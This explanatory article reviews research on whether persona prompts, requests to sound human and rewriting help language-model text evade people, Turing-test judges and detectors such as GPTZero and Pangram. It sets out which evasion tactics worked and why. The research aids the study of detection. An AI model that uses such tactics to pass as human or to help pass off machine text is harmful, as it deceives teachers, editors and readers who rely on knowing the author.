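# Does prompting a language model to imitate human conversation make its text harder to detect?

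## How AI text is detected and what a prompt can change

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to write school essays, product reviews, scientific abstracts and social media posts. Teachers, editors and moderators often want to know whether a person or a model wrote a text. Some rely on their own reading, and others use a detector, which is software that makes this judgment.

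Anyone who wants machine-written text to pass as human can try changing the prompt, the instructions the model receives before it writes. A common argument for doing so is that a persona or conversational setting makes the output more varied, that varied output looks more human, and that human-looking output is harder to detect. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

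*Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) asked a language model to rate how likely it was that pieces of student work were written by AI. On a written reflection, the ratings averaged 87.0 for plain AI answers and 68.8 for real students. The gap between the two sets of ratings was 0.84 on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap), and giving the AI a persona reduced it to 0.45. On a short-answer question, however, the rating model scored real students' work as more likely to be AI (74.1) than AI answers written without a persona (68.6) or with one (72.6). Because it ranked the two groups the wrong way round on that question, its ratings are poor evidence of how well a persona hides AI text.

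### How a prompt changes the next word

Given a prompt and the words written so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The software draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of all the separate draws:

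P(text | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

The probability of each word depends on the prompt as well as the text so far, so a new prompt can change the probability of every word. For example, after "I grew up in a small", the word "town" might have a probability of 70% and "fishing" 2% (these figures are invented). If the prompt says that the speaker comes from the Cornish coast, "fishing" might rise to 20%. Every prompt in the experiments works this way, and none of them changes the model itself.

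The experiments use four kinds of prompt. One is a direct request, which asks the model to sound human or to convince someone that it is human. For example, a student might ask for an essay on the causes of the First World War and add that it should read as though a person wrote it.

A persona prompt describes a character for the model to play. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested descriptions as short as "a PR manager". A more detailed prompt might describe a retired bus driver who writes in short sentences and grumbles about the weather.

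Conversation framing changes the task and need not mention a character. For example, the experimenter sets up an interview about working from home and has the model write the next answer, instead of asking it for 300 words on the subject.

A prompt can include samples of a real person's writing as style examples. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, showed models five passages by a published author and asked for a new piece in the same style. A prompt can also combine style examples with other techniques, which makes it hard to tell which one affected detection.

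### What assistant training does to the choice of words

The words a prompt can bring out depend on how the model was trained. Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. If it is given an instruction, it may continue as if the instruction were the first line of a document. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual next steps. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions and good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then collect people's preferences between competing answers and train the model towards the kind they preferred. The result is an assistant model, the kind nearly everyone uses in a chatbot.

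This second stage of training narrows the range of words a model is likely to choose. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing by the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step. A model that chose evenly among eight words would have a branching factor of 8. In the Llama families of open models, assistant training cut this number to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value overall. At the start of a reply, it could fall tenfold, from 12 to 1.2.

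Assistant models also vary less than base models across whole answers. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B each answered 200 questions ten times, and software grouped answers that shared much of their wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the assistant's fell into 3.58. Some of this repetition is not a flaw, since the questions came from a test of truthfulness and an assistant that keeps giving the right answer will repeat itself. The repetition in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) is harder to justify, because the prompts called for an even spread of choices and assistant models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

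Preference training seems to be the main reason that models' output becomes less varied. *Mind the Gap* (2025) followed two versions of the open model OLMo through their training stages and found that preference training reduced the diversity of their output much more than supervised fine-tuning did. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) relays one explanation, that raters tend to prefer wording to which a base model already gives a high probability, even when two answers are equally correct. The training would then reward conventional phrases. However, the same paper warns that with some models and datasets, the output is more varied than the human writing it should match.

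Particular training texts can also affect a model's writing. AI fiction often includes characters named Elara and Elias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the pairing of Elias with a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model.

Yang and colleagues give some reason to think a prompt can undo part of this narrowing. When they inserted unexpected context into a text, the branching factor rose again, at least locally. They also found that an opening typical of assistants, such as "Sure", narrowed a base model's choices. They hypothesize that assistant training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contained. If so, a prompt that steers elsewhere could recover some of the lost breadth, which gives the first step of the three-step claim a plausible mechanism. But inserting unexpected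 context is different from prompting a persona, and the mechanism alone doesn't establish how much breadth a persona would recover.

### People, predictability scores and trained classifiers

People are not very good at spotting AI text. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), participants told human tweets from AI tweets with 61.2% accuracy when the AI tweets came from models without extra training on tweets. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Participants expected AI tweets to be formal, neutral and generic, with proper grammar and too many emojis and hashtags, all of which a prompt can change.

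Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. The software runs a finished text through a language model of its own, often a small and old one such as GPT-2, and records the probability that this model gives to each word. The usual summary of those probabilities is perplexity. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)] )

The formula averages the logarithms of the word probabilities, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. If each word in a four-word text had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, the same as if the model were choosing between two equally likely words at every step. If one of the four words instead had a probability of 1 in 32, the perplexity would double to 4.

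Human writing contains more of these unlikely words. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, scored thousands of human and AI answers to the same questions with GPT-2 Small. The median perplexity was 44.3 for people and 11.4 for ChatGPT. In a randomly chosen pair of one human and one ChatGPT answer, the ChatGPT answer has the lower perplexity about 91% of the time. The AI texts in this benchmark came only from GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, both several generations old, so the exact figures may differ for current models.

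A perplexity detector scores text without the prompt that produced it, so a persona prompt can raise the text's perplexity. For a model prompted to play a Cornish speaker, the word "fishing" may be quite likely, but GPT-2 may give it a low probability because it doesn't have the prompt. Perplexity then rises even though the writing model chose a likely word. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPTZero* that the detector Binoculars compares the scores of two models to allow for words that are unlikely without a highly specific prompt.

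Trained classifiers learn from examples. Their makers collect many texts known to be human or AI and adjust a neural network until it separates the two, so nobody has to decide in advance whether vocabulary, punctuation or sentence rhythm matters most. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai are of this type. So is GPTZero, according to Adam and colleagues, most of whom work there and who describe a deep-learning classifier trained on labelled texts. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text, but the account by Adam and colleagues is more reliable. They also report generating the AI part of their training data with various prompting strategies, so a prompt that feels original to its user may resemble one already used to produce that data.

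Classifiers clearly outperform perplexity on the kind of text they were trained on. The best ones in the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues ranked an AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a human one more than 99% of the time, though all of them lost accuracy on texts from another source. Chat models are less accurate when simply asked whether a text is AI-written; GPT-4o-mini reached 91% at best. The study of student work used this kind of judge, which is another reason to treat its results with caution.

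Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their assistant versions the same human-written openings to continue, taken from news articles, college essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and screened out base-model texts that had degenerated. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistant texts and 9.2% of the base-model texts, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Because all of these texts were machine-written, the detectors were largely recognising the assistant style.

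The experiment is consistent with the three-step claim, because base models also have more varied output, but it does not establish the claim. Assistant training changes a lot besides variety, including polish, hedging and regular structure, and the classifiers might be responding to any of these.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI. For example, a detector that flags 90 of 100 AI-written texts and 2 of 100 human-written texts has a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

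Neither the miss rate nor the false-positive rate means much alone, because a detector that flagged everything would never miss AI text but would accuse every human writer. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever sets the threshold for "AI" reduces one error by increasing the other. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate and compare miss rates. Adam and colleagues fix it at 1% when they compare GPTZero with open-source detectors, arguing that false accusations seriously harm writers. Miss rates also depend on what counts as a miss. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed", and Epoch AI counted that as a miss when a model had written the whole text.

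A prompt can raise the miss rate, but it doesn't affect the false-positive rate unless the threshold changes, because false positives depend only on what people write. Commercial detectors' miss rates can't fall much, since they missed 1% or less of plainly prompted text in Epoch AI's tests. If a prompt gets more text through, the detector's owner can lower the threshold to catch it, but the detector will then wrongly flag some additional human writing.

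### Two things called variety

The word "varied" in the three-step claim covers two different properties. Lexical variety concerns a single text: how little it repeats its own words. Output diversity concerns a collection: how much a model's separate texts differ from one another. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a model describes a harbour on three occasions:

- Pale light slipped over the quiet harbour while gulls circled above.
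- Soft light slipped over the sleepy harbour while gulls wheeled above.
- Pale light crept over the quiet harbour while gulls wheeled overhead.

No sentence repeats a word, so each has the highest lexical variety possible. As a set they are nearly the same sentence. Now suppose three people describe the same place:

- It was cold, it was early and it was raining.
- We sat on the wall and ate chips on the wall.
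- Nobody fishes here now, nobody at all.

Every one of these repeats itself, and the only word that any two of them share is "and".

The simplest measure of lexical variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Its well-known defect is that it falls as a text gets longer, even if the writer's vocabulary is no poorer, because common words such as "the" and "was" recur while new ones get rarer. A text with 15 different words in 20 has a ratio of 0.75. If the next 20 words add only five new ones, the ratio drops to 0.50. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) connects the decline to Heaps' law, which holds that vocabulary grows in proportion to L^β, where L is the text length and β is below 1. Dividing by L gives a ratio that shrinks as L^(β−1).

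A persona prompt that only makes a model's replies shorter will raise their type-token ratio, which an experimenter could mistake for richer language. Length also affects measures of output diversity. When Kambhatla and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B, without a persona, to keep its answers about as long as a human's, its output scored as more diverse on all five of their measures.

One remedy is to average the ratio over every 50-word window in the text. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) applied this method to 240 essays by people and 120 by four ChatGPT models, all on the same question. The human groups averaged 38 to 39 different words per 50, while the models averaged 41 to 45, with the two newest highest. Scores also varied less within each model than within each human group, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8 for the models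 and 1.6 to 2.1 for the human groups. A classifier using only four length-independent measures of lexical variety sorted 97.2% of the test essays correctly.

In these essays, the AI text was already more varied than the human text, and the extra variety helped to identify it, which casts some doubt on the second step of the claim. The essays all answered one question, and Kendro and colleagues note that earlier studies found lower or mixed variety in AI text, especially from older models. But *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) also reports higher lexical variety in AI-written persuasive texts than in human ones.

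A text can have both high lexical variety and low perplexity, because a word can be new to the text and still be predictable in its context, as with the gulls above the harbour. Prompting a model to use more synonyms would therefore increase lexical variety but might barely change predictability.

The evidence on output diversity is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended query from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight different models on average, so answers were similar across models as well as within them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, since any two answers to the same question will resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. Some excess similarity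 remained in their stricter comparison, but much of it disappeared. They also found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity, which fairly directly supports the first step of the claim in the sense of output diversity.

It is less clear whether that helps anyone avoid detection, because a detector normally scores one text at a time. The harbour sentences look suspicious only side by side. A teacher with thirty essays on the same question may notice that they are alike, but software that receives a single essay can compare it with others only indirectly, through training on many earlier AI texts. The more those texts resemble one another, the easier it is for a classifier to learn what they have in common. A prompt would help against such a classifier only if it moved each text away from the features the classifier has learned, and texts can differ widely from one another while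 all keeping those features.

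## The Turing test with and without a persona

A person in a live chat and a detector scoring an essay usually each have only one sample of a machine's writing to go on, but the person can ask questions. The Turing test depends on this advantage. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as the "imitation game", a way to judge machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both of which try to pass as the human, and then decides which is which. The test also measures whether people can tell what they are talking to, so researchers can run it with different prompts to see which ones make the machine harder to spot.

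### Early tests with one partner

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, began with a simpler game, in which the judge talks to a single partner and then says whether it was a person or an AI. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran this game on a public website and analysed 4,730 conversations. Their prompts varied the model's personality and how many mistakes it should make. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 50% of games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and fits them into set patterns, passed as human in 22% of games, more often than GPT-4 did with several of the prompts.

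The 6% rests on only 18 games, because the website's software assigned more games to prompts that were already succeeding. Two GPT-4 personas with hundreds of games each had success rates of 50% and 31%, so giving a model a personality isn't enough by itself to make it convincing.

The 2023 test also offers weak evidence, since several of its groups were small, that variety alone does not make text seem human. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model draws less likely words, makes its output more varied without any change to the prompt, but this did not help every persona. One persona did much better at a temperature of 1 than at 0.7 (50% against 30%), another did about equally well at both, and a third did best at a middle setting. Telling the model to make more spelling and grammar errors had a more consistent effect, raising the success rate in all three comparisons.

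Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, then adapted the best prompt for a controlled experiment with 500 participants. After five minutes, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, the older GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people only 67%. Judges who decided that a partner was an AI often said it was forcing a persona or being too informal, so a persona can also make a machine easier to detect, though judges said the same of real people. Both language models had the persona in every game, so the experiment could not show how much the persona contributed.

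### A person and a machine at the same time

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added the missing comparison. They released the work in 2025 and published it, with a further experiment, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. This time they used Turing's original arrangement. Each judge had up to five minutes to question a person and an AI on a split screen, then chose one as the human, rated their confidence and explained the choice.

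The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human whom another participant questioned. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. Both prompts gave the same kind of background: the rules, a description of the chat window, recent news, and facts that the human players would know, such as their pay or the current course schedule. The control prompt then told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. The persona prompt added instructions about writing style and a character to play, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

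This experiment is the closest test of a persona against a direct request, because almost everything else stayed the same. The control model was given the goal and plenty of useful information, and lacked only a description of whom to play and how that person writes. However, both versions were in a chat, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of framing the task as a conversation.

Judges had to choose which of their two partners was human. If they could not tell the AI from the person, they would choose the AI in about half of the games. The table gives the number of games in which they chose the AI.

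| AI system | Students | Online workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, direct request | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, direct request | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
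| GPT-4o, direct request | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was prompted with a persona, judges picked it as the human over a real person nearly three times in four, twice as often as when it had no persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either population, although it was one of the most advanced models of its day.

Students were harder to fool than online workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, for example by asking a supposed fellow student about lunch spots on campus. But the persona helped about as much in both groups. For GPT-4.5, it added 41 percentage points among students and 33 among online workers. For Llama, it added 19 and 18. This gain is better evidence about prompting than the headline figure of 73%, which depends more on who the judges were.

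The direct request failed less clearly among online workers, where the two models' win rates of 42% and 47% were not significantly below one half. But with only 70 to 76 games for each model, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate shortfall.

Bergen's explanation in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes. On this view, the persona prompt supplies a judgement about what people expect, which the researchers had made through years of trial and error, rather than a new ability.

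### What judges relied on

Judges most often explained their choices by language style (27% of the reasons they gave), such as typing errors or wording that felt human. Another 23% concerned the flow of the exchange, such as whether a partner kept avoiding questions. Many judges reported only a gut feeling.

In 61% of games, judges made small talk about jobs or daily activities, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful for telling people from models, perhaps because training data contains so much writing about topics like love and the weather. In the 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. Better models may explain the change, but the two tests also differed in design.

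Judges identified the machine most often when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few did either. Those who did may have been better judges to begin with, so it isn't clear that teaching these tactics would help others.

Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. They were comparing their partners with their idea of a polite, helpful assistant, so a machine could seem more human by not sounding like one. This probably explains part of the persona's success, since the character it described was reserved and informal.

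Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot fully explain a win, because the machine must seem more human than the real person it is compared with. They are right about what winning requires, but that doesn't show that the machine displayed anything deeper than style, because judges who decide largely on style will also judge the real person on style.

### How much the comparison can support

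Jones and Bergen chose this persona after it performed best of five prompts in a pilot. The main results come from new games, so luck in the pilot did not inflate them. However, they compare a carefully selected persona with a direct request that nobody had refined in the same way. An average persona might add much less, as the wide range of results in 2023 suggests, and a longer direct request might do better.

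The persona prompt also combined a character with style instructions, and the experiment did not test these separately. A model given only the style instructions might have done just as well. The instructions may also have worked mainly by making messages short, which gave judges less evidence.

The model's win rate also depends on how convincing the human players were. They were strangers taking part for pay or course credit, and some may have made little effort to seem human. Jones and Bergen note that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Unconvincing human players could help explain why the win rate rose above one half, but they are a poor explanation for the gap between the two prompts, because both versions of the model faced players from the same pool.

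The judges were also not experts. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted their accuracy, but neither is the same as training in how to spot AI. Judges in the 2023 test improved as they played more games. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) reports that middle-school students got better at identifying AI players during a game and improved further on a second day. A persona that works on newcomers might work less well on people who have met it several times.

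In all of these games, the judges also saw only text and had no particular identity to check. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes the results as evidence of generic human-likeness in short conversations with strangers. Imitating a named individual is a separate problem, which Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested on the individual's friends and colleagues in *Who are you?* Machines may be easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

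The largest gap in the evidence for the three-step claim is that the main experiment did not measure variety. It shows that a persona fooled people, but not that the persona made the text more varied or that variety fooled them. Variety across outputs is an unlikely explanation, since each judge talked to GPT-4.5's character only once. The reasons judges gave suggest instead that the model's manner matched what they expected of a person.

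### Longer games, newer models and other judges

Judges had little time to question two witnesses at once in five minutes, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama in 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). The median conversation had 22 messages, and the number of messages had no effect on accuracy. Time pressure therefore doesn't explain why persona-prompted models pass. But the replication didn't include a model given only a direct request, without a persona, so it didn't retest how much the persona adds.

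In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had a separate group of 50 participants read transcripts from an earlier two-party test in which GPT-4o was given several different prompts. Participants judged GPT-4o human 84% of the time when it had an informal persona, 64% when it had a sarcastic, moody one, and 30% when a minimal prompt only asked it to persuade the judge. They judged real people human 73% of the time, less often than GPT-4o with the informal persona.

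These readers could not ask questions. Across all partners, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the people who had held the conversations, and the difference was not significant. The benefit of a persona thus extends to bystanders, who are the usual audience on a public forum. The 20-point difference between the two characters also suggests that the choice of persona matters.

Bergen's explanation, that models cannot easily work out what seems human, may already be out of date. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt for the machine's role. They used its prompt, adding only a rule that each answer should be about as long as the human player's. The prompt GPT-5.2 wrote gave it the persona of a casual young adult living in Finland.

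The games were in Finnish, and the researchers had predicted that the model would fail, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the formal written language. Instead, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. That is too few games to rule out some skill among the judges, who also lacked one possible clue because the model's answers were matched to the human's in length. But the result suggests that a newer model can supply the kind of persona that Jones and Bergen had to develop by hand, at least when asked for one. No game tested whether GPT-5.2 would have behaved this way after a plain request to seem human.

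Sixteen of the Finnish judges treated colloquial language as a sign that the writer was human. Of the 23 judgements they made on this basis, two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In most of these cases the AI had written the more colloquial answer. Informal language had become a misleading clue, because judges still believed that a machine could not produce it.

### Traits that separate people from models

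Judges' beliefs about human conversation can differ from how the people in these games wrote. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) looked for the real differences between human and model partners in 557 games from the five-minute experiments. The judges' explanations were often wrong, so the researchers had GPT-5 compare each pair of conversations, guess which partner was human and give reasons. This produced 2,735 statements, which they grouped and condensed into 32 traits.

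GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, looking only at what the unknown partner had written. A simple statistical model learned how much weight to give each rating when predicting whether that partner was human. Keeping the 16 traits with the largest weights barely reduced its accuracy, from 77.5% to 77.1%. The resulting score is

human-likeness = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆

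where each a is a rating, each w is the weight for that trait and b is a constant. A positive weight means that a higher rating makes the partner more likely to be human.

Brief, casual replies had by far the largest weight, at 1.37. If the other ratings stay the same, one extra point on this trait multiplies the estimated odds that the partner is human by about four. Small typing errors and uneven punctuation had the next-largest positive weight, at 0.71, and one extra point on that trait roughly doubles the odds.

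Other traits counted against being human, even though GPT-5 had proposed them as signs of a person. They included natural, idiomatic phrasing (−0.73), niche cultural references (−0.50), follow-up questions (−0.43), playful humour (−0.31) and slang (−0.22). Nearly half of the AI partners in these games were playing the persona, which used slang and knew internet culture. A statistical model trained on these games could therefore associate too much of this behaviour with machines. Alternatively, the traits may overlap, which would make each weight hard to interpret on its own. Hasan and colleagues warn that the weights describe this dataset and are not a universal measure.

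To test whether people notice what the score measures, the researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to produce conversations that scored higher. Participants played a doctor, chatted with two AI patients side by side and said which seemed more human. The trained version won 62% of its comparisons, while the original won 54% and GPT-4o-mini won 34%. No humans played patients, so the test shows only that the training made the model seem more human than other models. When asked what had guided their choices, 22 of 55 participants mentioned brevity.

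The training also changed how much the model's conversations differed from one another. Ratings for brevity, follow-up questions and direct answers became more uniform, while those for slang and references to recent activity became more varied. Apparently a model can seem more human while some of its habits become less varied. The ratings measure conversational behaviour, not wording, so they are only indirect evidence about output diversity.

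### The same conversations before software judges

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave the same 557 pairs of conversations to software and asked which partner was human. The persona lowered the accuracy of AI judges as well as people. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human in 96% of pairs when the AI had no persona and in 59% when it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%. The original human judges had fallen from 69% to 40% on these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

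The detector GPTZero's accuracy held steady, and it chose correctly in 89% of all pairs. Hager and colleagues attribute this to its use of word probabilities, in contrast to the chat models' reliance on meaning. That explanation is doubtful because GPTZero is a trained classifier, and DetectGPT, which does rely on word probabilities, was right in only 46% of pairs.

GPTZero's training data is a better explanation. GPTZero seems to have learned features of language-model text that remain when the model plays a character and that people and chat models don't notice. Its accuracy fell to 59% when the machine was ELIZA, whose canned replies are unlike the output of any language model, while Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

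GPTZero had an easier task than most detectors face, because it only had to pick which of two conversations involved an AI. When it labelled each partner's messages separately, its accuracy was 77%. Hager and colleagues give no separate figure for the persona in that setting, so the persona may still raise GPTZero's miss rate when it scores only one conversation.

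## Asking directly for text that sounds human

In the live chats, telling GPT-4.5 to convince the judge that it was human worked only half as well as giving it that instruction and a character to play. Someone who wants an essay or a review to pass as human can ask for that in the original prompt, or give the model a finished text and ask for a more human version. The request can be one sentence or pages of advice about habits to avoid. An essay is usually far longer than one side of a five-minute chat, so a detector has more text to analyze.

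### A short request in the original prompt

Briefly asking a model to sound human has rarely made its text harder to detect. Cai and Cui (2023), in *Evade ChatGPT Detectors via a Single Space*, found that asking ChatGPT to answer like a human did not help its answers pass the detectors of that time, and that mild changes of style hardly helped.

Asking a more recent model to sound human also failed to make its text harder to detect. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with and without such a request. On Pangram 4's scale, where 1 means entirely AI, its texts averaged 0.82 with the request and 0.77 without it. Nearly all of that increase came from one of the four tasks, so the request was probably useless rather than harmful.

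*“Write like a human”, measured* (2026), by the web agency Opace, reports a larger test of short requests. Opace was testing its own detector, so it had an interest in the result, but it published its counts and an earlier version's poor results. The test used 654 long articles by 13 models, none of them in the detector's training data. The detector flagged 200 of 207 articles written from a plain prompt (96.6%) and 211 of 223 written with a request to write like a human (94.6%). The remaining articles followed a house style guide.

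A gap of two percentage points could easily be chance, but the gap was wider when Opace kept only the first 512 words of each article. The detection rate was then 90.3% without the request and 79.8% with it, so the request doubled the miss rate from about 10% to about 20%. The request does change the text, but a full article, typically about 1,600 words, contains enough other evidence to identify it as machine-written.

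Opace's previous detector was much easier to fool. The request cut its detection rate from 55.9% to 19.8% on an earlier set of articles. Opace then trained the new detector with extra weight on articles that models wrote in response to such requests. The two tests used different articles and thresholds, so they don't measure exactly how much the retraining helped, but they suggest that a short request works mainly against detectors trained on little text of this kind.

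The same assistant model also still writes the text after a short request, and classifiers largely recognise the assistant style. To measure how far that style is from human writing, Anand and colleagues started from each word of a text and found the longest run of words that also appeared in a large collection of text from before 2023. Human continuations had the longest shared runs on average, followed by those of base models and then those of assistant models. One sentence in a prompt is a small change compared with the training that produced this difference.

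### Rewriting machine text to sound human

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested rewriting on texts from M4, a public collection of human and machine writing that includes how-to articles, Reddit posts and scientific abstracts. Bloomz, an older open model, had written most of the machine texts. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, rewrite machine texts three times, asking it to make them sound more human and to vary the sentences. The detector was a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts.

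After three rounds, the classifier still flagged 95% of the rewrites. Creanga and Dinu also measured verb variety, the type-token ratio of the verbs alone. It rose from 0.77 in the machine originals to 0.92 in the rewrites, further from the human average of 0.57. They call this effect "statistical amplification" and conclude that the rewrites became easier to detect. If they are right, the second step of the three-step claim fails here, because asking for more human text made it more varied but less like human writing.

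The paper's figures contradict its conclusion about detection. The classifier's mean score fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491, and 5% of the rewrites escaped detection, while none of the originals did. The originals also scored so close to the maximum of 1 that rewriting could not have raised their scores noticeably. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting mostly failed to hide the text, but it could not have shown that rewriting made the text easier to detect.

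The rise in verb variety is also doubtful, because it was measured with a type-token ratio, which rises as a text gets shorter. The rewrites had 18 verbs on average, compared with 50 in the originals and 62 in the human texts. Multiplying the average verb counts by the average ratios gives roughly 17 different verbs in a rewrite and 38 in an original, so by this estimate the rewriting cut the number of different verbs by more than half.

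A simple model gives a sense of how much length could matter. Suppose a writer picks each verb at random from N equally likely verbs. In a text with L verbs, the expected verb variety is

verb variety = (N/L) × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^L]

An imaginary writer who picks each verb at random from a list of 87, with equal chances, would have a verb variety of 0.76 in a text of 50 verbs, about the same as the machine originals, and 0.91 in a text of 18 verbs, almost as high as the rewrites. For the human texts, a list of 49 verbs fits best, and cutting those texts to 18 verbs would raise their verb variety from 0.57 to 0.84. Real writers use a few verbs such as "be" and "have" constantly, so they repeat themselves sooner, and the true figures for short texts are probably lower. Even so, length alone could explain much of the rise in verb variety from the originals to the rewrites, and the rewrites would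 look less unusual beside human texts of the same length.

Creanga and Dinu also did not include a control in which Mistral rewrote the texts without being asked to make them sound human, so any rewrite by Mistral might have had the same effect.

The classifier's false alarms make the 95% hard to interpret. At the same threshold, it flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. In an equal mix of rewrites and human abstracts, only about 55% of the texts it flagged would be AI-written. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false alarms, but the classifier then detected just 1.2% of machine texts. The paper also reports that the classifier separated human from machine text perfectly in every category, including abstracts. That is difficult to reconcile with these results, because with perfect separation some threshold would have avoided both kinds of error.

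Creanga and Dinu suspect that the classifier responds to formality, because it labeled formal human texts as machine-written but not casual Reddit posts. If so, it may have flagged the rewrites because they were formal, whatever else the request had changed.

Baidya and colleagues offer better evidence that rewriting can make AI text easier to detect, because most of their classifiers had room to improve. They took 200 AI-written answers from each of two collections and had a small Qwen model rewrite them lightly in a more human tone, then rewrite the results more heavily. They measured how reliably five trained classifiers scored AI texts as more likely to be AI-written than human texts. Light rewriting made the classifiers more reliable in nine of ten comparisons.

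Heavy rewriting made the ranking worse than for the originals in eight of the ten, but the classifiers still flagged between 65% and 92% of the texts. Baidya and colleagues suggest that light rewriting adds the rewriting model's own patterns to those already in the text. They did not test a neutral rewrite either, so the effect may not have come from the human tone.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that asking a model to sound human can make its text too varied. Opace measured how much neighbouring sentences have in common, reasoning that people keep using a term once they have introduced it, while models tend to switch to synonyms. Given one human and one AI text at random, this measure alone told them apart about 79% of the time when the AI had a plain prompt, and 88% when the prompt asked for human-sounding writing. The same request made the presence of formatting marks a weaker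 clue, lowering its figure from 86% to 77%.

### Explaining to a child or writing like an expert

Creanga and Dinu also had Mistral write 300 new texts, three on each of 100 topics. One explained the topic to a young child, one was neutral and one was at PhD level. They call these personas, but the child version is only loosely a persona prompt because it describes the reader, not the writer.

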